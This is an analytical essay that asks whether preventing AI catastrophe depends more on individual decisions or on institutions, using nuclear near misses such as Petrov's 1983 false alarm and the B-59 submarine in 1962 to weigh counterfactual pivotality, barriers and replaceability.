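# How much catastrophic AI risk depends on individual decisions and how much on institutions: evidence from nuclear near misses

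## What does it mean for a catastrophe to hinge on one person?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but warning computers have reported attacks that nobody had launched, and a radar crew has mistaken a research rocket for a missile. An event that could have led to catastrophe but did not is called a near miss. Popular accounts tend to credit one person with stopping each near miss from becoming a catastrophe, usually an officer who refused to do what the rules required. Historians and security analysts have asked whether those officers were necessary or whether the system around them would have caught the error anyway. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI). A small number of companies build systems that some researchers think could cause a catastrophe, and people who want to prevent one must decide whether to focus on the individuals at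 those companies or on the rules that bind them.

Researchers disagree about how much luck was involved in nuclear near misses. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London research institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) listed 13 cases of near nuclear use, from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to the 2001–2002 standoff between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individual decisions, often against protocol, had "saved the day" on several occasions. Their best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The French security analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *"On the brink"—really?* and rejected luck as the explanation. Tertrais argued that the people in charge of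 nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

Both studies credit human beings, but Lewis and colleagues stress people who stepped outside the rules, while Tertrais stresses the prudence of those who ran the system. They disagree more sharply about how close the incidents came to war, and that dispute is still open. In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, a follow-up from Chatham House, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) acknowledged a great deal of debate over which incidents were close calls. Documents alone cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on what would have happened next.

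### An alarm and four checks

The sentence "this officer prevented a nuclear war" can mean that the officer acted last, that the officer acted well, or that the outcome would have been different without the officer. Writers on near misses often switch between these meanings. A log or a witness can usually show who acted last. Whether that person acted well depends on what he or she knew at the time. The third meaning is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing, such as the person on duty, had been different. A decision is pivotal only if a counterfactual about it is true, namely that the outcome would have changed had the decision gone the other way.

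An invented case shows how the three can differ. A faulty computer reports incoming missiles, and the report has to pass four checks before anyone fires. A duty officer decides whether to believe the screen, a radar crew looks for the same missiles, a general staff weighs the report against what it knows of the political situation, and a head of government then orders a launch or waits. One night the duty officer, who knows that the computer failed a test that morning, judges the report false and passes nothing up, and no war follows.

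The officer acted last and acted well, but the decision not to pass on the alarm was not pivotal if the radar crew would have found an empty sky a few minutes later and the staff would then have dropped the matter. The same decision prevents a war if the radar is down for repair, the staff forwards every alert without comment, and the head of government has resolved to fire on any warning. Under those conditions, the officer would also prevent a war by sleeping through the alarm, though nobody would call that acting well.

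Each of the four checks is a barrier, meaning anything, human or technical, that must fail before an error becomes a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three later barriers would independently let through one false alarm in ten. If the duty officer had passed the alarm on, the chance of a launch would have been 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each barrier failed half the time, it would have been one in eight. But if the staff and the head of government simply trust whatever the radar crew tells them, the three barriers are no longer independent and work as one, which raises the chance from one in a thousand to one in ten.

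The estimate must also account for replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing in a person's place. Without this officer, a colleague would have been at the desk. If nine colleagues in ten would also have rejected the alarm, and the later barriers all fail one time in a thousand, replacing the officer with a colleague adds only 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand, to the chance of a launch. If nine in ten would have passed the alarm on, to barriers that each fail half the time and all fail with probability 0.125, the replacement adds 0.9 × 0.125, or about 11 percentage points. The two nights would look identical from the outside, and nobody has such figures for real cases, so historians have to infer them roughly from procedures, equipment records and the testimony of people who held the same post.

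### People inside institutions

Individual discretion is a person's freedom to depart from rules, orders or routine. Institutional structure is the rules, devices, chains of command, incentives and laws that shape what people can do and are likely to do. How much an individual's discretion matters depends heavily on this structure, as American launch procedures show unusually clearly.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the launch of land-based missiles as a vote. Five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three crews, six officers in all, refused the order. On a missile submarine, a launch reportedly requires the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch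 control officer, so a refusal by any one of them could at least delay it. An officer who refused alone on land might show the same courage but would not affect the launch.

Institutions also select and shape the people who exercise discretion. The American armed forces select, train and certify the aides who carry the president's launch briefcase, and the law obliges service members to refuse illegal orders, so even a refusal can have an institutional source. Individuals in turn shape institutions by writing the rules and bending them. In his US Senate testimony, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) divided nuclear command into hardware (the devices), software (the procedures that govern them) and "wetware" (the people who carry out the procedures). He ranked people above procedures and procedures above devices. He also described a "paradox of control",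 in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or fully understand. Over time, subordinates change how the command structure works in practice, even though the official structure stays the same.

The shares of credit due to the person and the system need not add up to 100 per cent, so it is better to ask how much the risk would change if one particular thing were different, such as the officer, the training, the sensor or the policy on when to fire. Suppose a recruitment policy puts a sceptical engineer at the warning desk, and the engineer rejects a false alarm that the usual recruit would have passed on to a leader ready to fire. Removing either the policy or the engineer's decision would result in war, so each made the whole difference and their shares add up to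 200 per cent. If there are instead two working barriers in a row, and either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing. Each barrier on its own therefore made no difference, although removing both would have been fatal.

### From sensor to leader

The American warning system is comparatively well documented. An intercontinental missile can cross between Russia and the United States in under thirty minutes. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, and ground stations send the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska and the command centre in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain and the United States can pick up the missile roughly ten minutes into its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls the principle behind this pairing "dual phenomenology", which means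 that the assessment draws on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The pairing is meant to provide the independence on which the one-in-a-thousand figure rested, since a fault that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor should not affect a radar.

Officers then bring more and more senior people into a conference, ending with the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and has no legal duty to consult anyone. If a massive attack seemed to be under way, they would probably call the president at once. In Knight-Boyle's reconstruction, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Pentagon centre could send out the order within a minute, and land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes after their crews received it, after which nobody could recall them. The radars may confirm the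 attack before the president decides, but a president under that pressure might not wait for them.

Much then depends on whether a government is prepared to wait for a warhead to land before it retaliates. Under a policy of launch on warning, it fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, because missiles in fixed silos are easy targets and could be destroyed on the ground. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and strike back with whatever survives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that current American policy allows this, and that waiting gives the president more time and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, but would be catastrophic if the alarm were real. The choice also affects how much depends on people lower down. If a government waits for detonations, a computer fault is very unlikely to cause a launch, because nothing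 explodes. Launch on warning removes that safeguard, so operators and advisers have to recognise the false alarm.

Nuclear command and control has to meet what specialists call the always/never requirement. As Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe it in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, operators must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. These demands conflict. If commanders far from Washington may fire on their own authority, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but a confused commander can start a war. The United States accepted a version of this trade-off for decades. According to Knight-Boyle, the commander of NORAD had advance authority until 1992 to use low-yield nuclear weapons in defence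 of American and Canadian territory, under severe restrictions. Devices can involve the same trade-off. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never* describes coded locks as an engineered barrier against unauthorised use, but a lock also blocks an authorised launch if its code fails to arrive.

Discretion makes it hard to meet both demands, because an officer who can disbelieve a false alarm can also disbelieve a real one. Governments could have avoided this problem by taking people out of the launch sequence. Feaver testified that this had been technically possible for decades, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it foolhardy. On this view, people add risks to the system but also create chances to reduce them.

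### Decisions at an AI company

A frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable AI models, has no equivalent of a launch order and makes its most important decisions over weeks and months: whether to train a more powerful model, whether to deploy it internally before outsiders have seen it, whether to release it, and whether to pause. Training may create a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, such as breaking into computer networks. Internal deployment can give a poorly understood model access to the company's own code and machines. Release makes the model available to people who mean harm, and a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. A pause gives the company time for testing, though a rival may use the same months to catch up. Any of these decisions could be pivotal in the same sense as the duty officer's if a handful of people made it and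 no board, regulator or competitor would have cancelled its effect.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave a reason to doubt that single choices usually decide whether a catastrophe happens. They wrote that analysts tended to sort AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically or maliciously, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, the malicious user or the careless engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation so that even competent and well-meaning people feel pressed into dangerous choices. Their example is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which on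 one prominent but still contested reading helped bring on the First World War.

They drew the distinction by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. People who think in terms of misuse or accident expect the danger to fall, while those who take the structural view expect the level of risk to stay about the same in many situations. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

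Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency braking off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rightly took this as evidence for looking at incentives. But one engineer who insisted on keeping the braking on might well have saved a life. The pressure would have remained, so another shortcut would still have been likely later. A decision can be pivotal for a single event and barely change the long-run risk. The same is true when an officer stops one false alarm in a warning system that will produce more of them.

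## Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a nuclear war in 1983?

Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces. On the night of 25–26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. Shortly after midnight the bunker's computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false, and many people have since concluded that he prevented a nuclear war. He made a good decision under great pressure, but the Soviet Union would probably not have fired even if he had reported the attack as real.

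### Sunlight over Montana

The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had only recently come into full service. They were meant to give the Soviet leadership about 30 minutes' warning of an attack. Ground radars gave at most about 15, because they could not detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon. The military formally accepted the satellite system in December 1982, although its commanders knew that it worked poorly. Colonel General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the missile and space defence troops, wrote that its performance left much to be desired. His memoirs appear with his colleagues' recollections in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a Russian memorial volume compiled by Pozdeev (2019).

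Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what the satellite on watch could see that night. It was almost 32,000 km up and viewed the United States at a grazing angle, across the edge of the Earth. The Soviet designers had chosen this angle so that a long path through the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But at the moment of the alarm, the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line, which could happen near the autumn equinox. Forden and his colleagues guessed that high clouds over the base, above most of the absorbing air, had reflected bright infrared light into the satellite's heat sensors. By this account, the computer counted five launches as one cloud after another reflected the sunlight.

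The cloud explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with the investigators' findings. Major General Yevgeny Gavrilin, who took part in the inquiry, recalled in Pozdeev's volume that the fault arose as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between night and day.

Petrov described the alert in the bunker to the BBC for *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded, a red screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren went off again. After the system reported more launches, the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They could also look directly at the picture from the satellite's sensors, without the computer's interpretation, and they saw no missiles. Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction.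 When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He said in a Sun Journal article that relations with the United States could hardly have been worse, but that an attacker would have had to be crazy to begin a war that way. The system was new and had produced false alarms before. He was also suspicious because the alert was so clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions.

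Petrov also mentioned that ground radar showed no missiles. That was weak evidence in the first few minutes, because radar would not yet have detected real missiles. The lack of visual confirmation was stronger evidence, since a real launch should have been visible at once.

### Why Petrov might have mattered

The alarm was more serious than an ordinary fault because the computer had classed it as an attack, and Petrov's job was to judge whether such warnings were genuine. It also came at a bad time. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders were already nervous about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for November. The National Security Archive (2018), which collects declassified documents, has published evidence that the Soviets really did fear a surprise attack. In November 1983 the defence minister,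 Dmitry Ustinov, publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union could not tell a NATO exercise from an attack. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1989 that they could not rule out a pre-emptive Soviet strike on NATO in a crisis. Neither document is about the September alarm, but both make it easier to imagine a Soviet leader believing it.

Petrov may also have been an unusual officer to have on duty. He told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought that any of them would have reported the alarm as real. Votintsev, who was strict about discipline, called him a true professional and said his regular job was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and programs. His work on the software put him in a good position to distrust it. But every unit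 in Votintsev's command had such a department, so the Soviet military had at least arranged to have people like Petrov nearby.

Petrov said that he had only been doing his job and did not think of himself as a hero, but also that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night". He put his confidence that the alarm was false at 50-50. In an Associated Press interview, published by The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), he said he had no time to wonder whether he might start a third world war because he was busy deciding whether to trust the computer. His superiors praised him at first, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, and he said they promised him a reward. They later reprimanded him over paperwork instead. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that the military had rushed into service.

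Petrov's opinion of his colleagues is the best evidence that a different officer would have reported the alarm as real, but it does not show what their superiors would have done with the report.

### What happened above the duty officer

Forden and colleagues (2000) counted Petrov among the unsung heroes of the Cold War and called the incident "all but disastrous", but wrote that it was unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time, or how. One of them, Pavel Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, has since reconstructed the procedure. He concludes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely".

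Serpukhov-15 had at least three levels of command above it. Its warnings went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff, which alone could start the procedure for a nuclear response. Podvig thinks that the computer's alarm travelled up this whole chain automatically and that Petrov's assessment followed it. If so, Petrov could not have held the alarm back, because the officers above him already had it and were deciding what to make of it. Podvig found no evidence that any of them were prepared to treat the alarm as a real attack, or that the General Staff considered acting on it.

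The three levels of command were not independent checks, however, because in the first minutes the higher command posts had little to go on except the same satellite data and Petrov's opinion of it. If he had confirmed the attack, they might well have relied heavily on his word. The radars would have provided an independent check about 15 minutes after the supposed launches by detecting no missiles. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars before retaliating in any case.

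Podvig mainly argues that the procedure required stronger evidence than radar data. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff judged an alarm to be valid, its duty officer would set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. The General Secretary, who led the Communist Party and in practice the country, almost certainly could not order a launch alone. If those on the call agreed, they would issue what Podvig calls the preliminary command, which made the forces technically able to receive a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, which would normally mean detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decide against it.

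If the leaders waited, the first explosions might kill them. The preliminary command therefore also authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation, but only if it had both confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Soviet planners discussed an automatic mode, often called the "Dead Hand", but the documents Podvig cites suggest that the idea never won enough support and that the system never ran that way.

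If Petrov had confirmed the attack, every officer above him had believed it, and nobody had waited for the radars, the leaders might have issued the preliminary command. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high, since the command did not itself launch anything. The forces would then have waited for explosions, and there would have been none. Issuing the command would still have been dangerous, because it would have removed a safeguard at a tense time, but a launch would have required a further, quite different failure.

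The Soviet Union had practical reasons for accepting this delay. In the late 1960s a high-level commission rejected launch on warning in favour of absorbing an attack before retaliating. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The country also had no radars far beyond its borders, so a leader who wanted both satellites and radar to confirm an attack would have had almost no time left to decide. According to one Soviet document, the military expected to lose about 85 per cent of its mobile launchers and still be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but a launch order still depended on detecting the first explosions.

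### How firm is this reconstruction?

Podvig acknowledges that the system would technically have allowed the leaders to launch on warning, although he thinks doing so would have been extremely risky for them. Other Russian specialists describe Soviet policy differently. Dvorkin (2015), for example, listed launch on warning among the three types of nuclear strike that the Cold War produced. Part of this disagreement may come from translation, because writers often use "launch on warning" for a Russian term that Soviet planners applied to firing after the first warheads had landed.

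General Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, gave evidence that is harder to reconcile with Podvig's account. In an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, he recalled that the country's leaders needed at least three or four minutes to reach a decision in exercises, and that missile officers worried about the General Secretary taking too long. The new American Pershing II missiles could reach Moscow from Europe in six to eight minutes. Such time pressure suggests that the leaders did not expect to wait for explosions. But Yesin was speaking mainly about November, and in September the Americans were still preparing to deploy the Pershings. A missile from Montana would have taken about half an hour. The leaders may also have needed to hurry only to issue the preliminary command before a strike could kill them,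 which would be compatible with Podvig's account.

Nobody outside the Soviet system knows for certain who had to join the leaders' conference call, or how much freedom the crew of the reserve command post would have had. Podvig describes documentary evidence about accidents as "virtually nonexistent", so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Much of his account of the command procedure rests on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich and a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes for decades.

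The people who dealt with the 1983 alarm disagree about basic facts. Votintsev dated it to July and wrote that Petrov stopped the false information from reaching the early-warning system's command post. Major General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit and arrived at the bunker that night, said the information did reach that post and that Petrov then reported it as false. Gavrilin recalled that the information never went beyond the warning system to the country's main command posts, whereas Podvig believes it reached the General Staff. Votintsev and Gavrilin also disagree about who chaired the investigation.

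Some of these witnesses also had reasons to favor a particular version of events. Gavrilin remembered three days and nights of argument in which the commanders tried to clear their crews and the designers' representatives tried to blame them. Sobinov insisted that Petrov had simply followed instructions, and dismissed his fame as political speculation meant to play up a Russian threat. Still, Sobinov's version of how far the alarm went has some independent support. Forden and his co-authors thought Petrov's own account suggested that officers higher up were calling him for more information, which they would have done only if they already knew about the alarm.

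Whether Petrov broke the rules is also uncertain. The BBC described his decision as a breach of his instructions, and Petrov said that the protocol required him to rely on the computer's readings. Sobinov said that he and his crew had acted correctly under the same instructions. If Sobinov was right, Petrov's post required him to use judgement, and the Soviet military deserves some of the credit for putting a person there to do it. If Petrov was right, he departed from the protocol at his own discretion. None of them quoted the instructions, which would settle the question.

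These disputes do not much weaken the conclusion that Petrov probably did not prevent a war. Even if Votintsev was right and Petrov did keep the alarm from going any further, an alarm he passed on would still have had to get past the officers above him, the radars and the wait for explosions. His decision prevented a war only if the leadership would otherwise have abandoned its normal procedure because of five reported missiles. That could have happened, since frightened people do not always follow procedure, but there is no sign that anyone was close to doing it.

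Podvig's argument applies less well to the present. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons if Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies, and a 2024 revision added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons as a condition. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain and that the underlying procedure has probably not changed. If Russia did move to launch on warning, an officer in Petrov's position would matter much more than Petrov did.

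### Other false alarms

Petrov's alarm was one of many, and the others help show what might have happened without him. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar station in the eastern Soviet Union wanted to show a visiting senior party official how the system worked, and ran the main computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Podvig describes a similar mistake in March 1979, when a computer treated the path of an American missile, which the crew used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

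The 1978 incident is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if Petrov had let the alarm stand. People at the station reported a false attack as real, and the command post that received the report caught the error. The same command post was directly above Petrov in the chain of command five years later. The 1978 error was probably easier to catch, though, because a telephone call to the station could have revealed the demonstration, while in 1983 the crew had checked their equipment and found no fault. The 1978 cancellation also came only seven minutes before the predicted impact, which is not very reassuring.

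The best-known Russian case after the Cold War also looks less dangerous than it once did. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. The rocket was also much larger than any launched from the site before.

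The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his Cheget, or "nuclear suitcase", during the incident. The Cheget is the terminal through which Russian leaders would send the preliminary command. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used it, although many accounts have treated this as a moment when a president came close to ordering a nuclear strike. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if he did use it on the 25th, standard procedure would have let him and the military leaders issue only the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

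An incident from the mid-1970s is better evidence about the people in the system. A technical malfunction generated an order to go on combat alert and sent it to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated the land-based missiles. These ranged from the service's central command post down to individual divisions. One division obeyed and put its unit on alert. All the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

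By design, the order could only raise the forces' readiness, so even if all thirty centres had obeyed, they would not have launched anything. But the design does not explain why nearly all of them refused. The equipment had failed and the procedure called for them to obey, so the officers' judgement stopped the error. About 29 command centres are unlikely to have all had an exceptional person on duty. More likely, the officers shared a habit of doubting orders and alarms that did not fit the situation. They may also have telephoned one another, in which case the 29 refusals could reflect only a few separate decisions.

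Podvig finds the same habit in other Soviet incidents and attributes it to two common beliefs, that a nuclear war would come only after a long crisis and that the equipment was unreliable. Petrov gave much the same reasons for his decision. This makes it less likely that he was the only officer at Serpukhov-15 who would have doubted the alarm. The comparison is loose, though, because the men who ignored the alert order served in a different branch and had no siren or screen indicating that missiles were on the way.

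The Soviet military deliberately created part of this habit by teaching its officers what a real attack would look like. The rest came from years of working with bad equipment, and no one had planned it as a safety measure. Better equipment would probably have weakened the habit.

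## Did single officers matter more in October 1962 and November 1983?

If Petrov had confirmed the 1983 alarm, his superiors, the radars and the wait for nuclear explosions could still have prevented a launch. There are far fewer checks on a submarine captain who cannot reach his headquarters. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while American warships surrounded them. Vasili Arkhipov, a staff officer on board, helped to calm him. Arkhipov has a better claim than Petrov to have prevented a nuclear explosion, although the witnesses disagree about what he did. A British intelligence officer in Moscow in November 1962 and an American general in Europe in November 1983 also chose not to act on alarming signs, but if they had acted, more people could still have prevented a war.

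### The hunt for B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet Union wanted a submarine base. Each carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead of 10 to 15 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. After President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba on 22 October, the US Navy searched for the submarines without knowing that they had nuclear weapons.

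The navy had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves, but not to attack them. Its ships signaled them by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. Washington sent a notice explaining the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders told interviewers decades later that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Some American sailors also used their own discretion in a way that made the signal more frightening than their superiors intended and the situation more dangerous. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer USS Beale, said at a 2002 conference that his crew resented having to use only practice charges. According to the National Security Archive, the crew stuffed real hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the tubes fell apart deep in the water.

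Arkhipov described the conditions on board in a 1997 talk, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The hottest compartments reached 60–65°C, carbon dioxide rose to several times the normal level, drinking water ran short, and sailors fainted, recovered and went back to work. Contact with Moscow was unreliable. Dubivko, who commanded the submarine B-36, wrote in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that he had to send one report 48 times before headquarters answered. The crews followed the crisis largely through American radio, and B-36 picked up Kennedy's warning of a possible thermonuclear war.

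The captains also had reason to fear the consequences of surfacing. After the voyage, Dubivko heard that Marshal Grechko, who received the captains' reports at the Defence Ministry, had said he would rather have sunk than surfaced. A naval commission looked for breaches of the rules, though the head of the navy eventually ordered that nobody punish the captains.

### What the witnesses remembered

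Historians know about the incident mainly from men who described it more than thirty years later. The story became public through Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59. In his account, available in English as the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, the worst moment came under water. Explosions had shaken the hull for about four hours, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Orlov recalled that Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

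Arkhipov gave a different account in 1997, in his only known public statement about the incident. He said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers steered on the surface, shining searchlights and firing their cannons. The lights blinded Savitsky, and for a moment he could not give orders. Once he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft were firing past the submarine.

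Arkhipov did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or any part he had played. But he did say that the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. He used the words "that is war" to describe what would have followed, when nobody under water would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at them or past them.

He had reasons to say less than he knew. He began the talk by attacking the newspaper that had first published the story, which he considered part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. Savitsky was dead and could not defend himself. The commanders had kept quiet about the incident from the start, leaving it out of the report they drafted in December 1962.

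Ryurik Ketov, who commanded the submarine B-4, gave details that Arkhipov had left out. He spoke in 2012 to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive, which later published a summary (National Security Archive, 2022). Ketov said that Savitsky believed the war had begun, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, and started down into the submarine, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. In his account, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

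The historian Serhii Plokhy has since drawn on the memories of two more B-59 officers, Anatoly Leonenko, who was in charge of the torpedo launchers, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator. According to Peace News, which compared the accounts, both men remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo readied while the submarine was submerged and then changing his mind, much as Orlov had. Leonenko also described a second order, after the submarine had surfaced. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's book, quotes Leonenko passing on an order to prepare to fire. If he remembered correctly, the captain's command got further than Ketov believed.

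Savitsky may therefore have lost his temper twice, once under water and once on the tower, and each witness may have described the part he knew. He very probably gave some kind of order to prepare the torpedo. Three men who were on board remember one, although Orlov's story was already public when the other two accounts appeared and may have influenced them. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given such an order. But those commanders had not been on board, and one of them, Ketov, told Savranskaya otherwise ten years later.

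It is much less certain how close the crew came to firing. The Archive describes Savitsky as calling for a launch, but the specific orders the witnesses recall were to prepare the weapon. Of these witnesses, only Arkhipov saw the exchange on the tower.

They also differ on what calmed the captain. Orlov gave some of the credit to Savitsky himself, while Ketov credited Arkhipov and the man blocking the stairs. Plokhy adds two Americans on the destroyer USS Cony. Its captain, William Morgan, told a 23-year-old ensign, Gary Slaughter, to apologise by flashing light for the aircraft's actions. Arkhipov saw the message, which gave him more evidence to show Savitsky.

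### Whose consent did Savitsky need?

Orlov wrote only that Savitsky consulted two other officers, and Plokhy does not confirm that they voted. Popular accounts often describe a vote among the three in which Arkhipov refused his consent.

The rules for firing the nuclear torpedo are unclear. Savranskaya has said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire it. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board. On another submarine, B-130, the officer who guarded the nuclear torpedo told his captain that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. But the National Security Archive's 2012 posting describes oral instructions that let the captains use the weapon if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.

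If the officer on B-130 was right, Savitsky had no authority to use the torpedo on his own. But the submarine could not reach Moscow, so the rule would have had no effect unless someone on board insisted on it. None of these accounts mentions a coded lock or any other device that would have stopped a crew from firing without permission. Only the other men on board could have stopped him. Maslennikov could have objected, and the men at the torpedo tubes could have refused or stalled, but they were as hot and tired as the captain and knew less about what was happening above them.

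### How much depended on Arkhipov?

Arkhipov was on B-59 by chance. He was the brigade's chief of staff and held the same rank as Savitsky, though some accounts wrongly describe him as the commander of all four submarines. Dubivko recorded that the brigade's commander, Captain Agafonov, sailed on B-4 and Arkhipov on B-59. If they had swapped places, Agafonov would have been with Savitsky and might have done just as well. Few people would now know of Arkhipov, because he would have been on the only one of the four submarines that escaped close pursuit.

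Two other submarines that the Americans forced to the surface are the best available guide to what might have happened without Arkhipov. He was not aboard either one, and neither fired. Dubivko surfaced B-36 when its batteries ran out, and he had seen no aggressive action from the ships following him. On B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his men to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, but Burr and Blanton report that he was trying to impress his political officer. He told his subordinates that he had no intention of using the nuclear torpedo, "because we would go up with it if we did".

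These cases suggest that most captains would not have fired, and Savitsky may already have stopped himself once that day. But he is the only one of the three whom witnesses describe as believing the war had begun, and aircraft were firing close to his submarine in the dark. If the stairway had been clear and nobody had called him back, he might have dived believing he was under attack, with a weapon his instructions may have allowed him to use. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a launch, but it was probably a good deal higher than the chance that Petrov's alarm would have led to one.

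A calm officer could do little to prevent an accident, which Orlov thought was more likely than a deliberate launch, given how badly the men and machines were holding up. Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that poor communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

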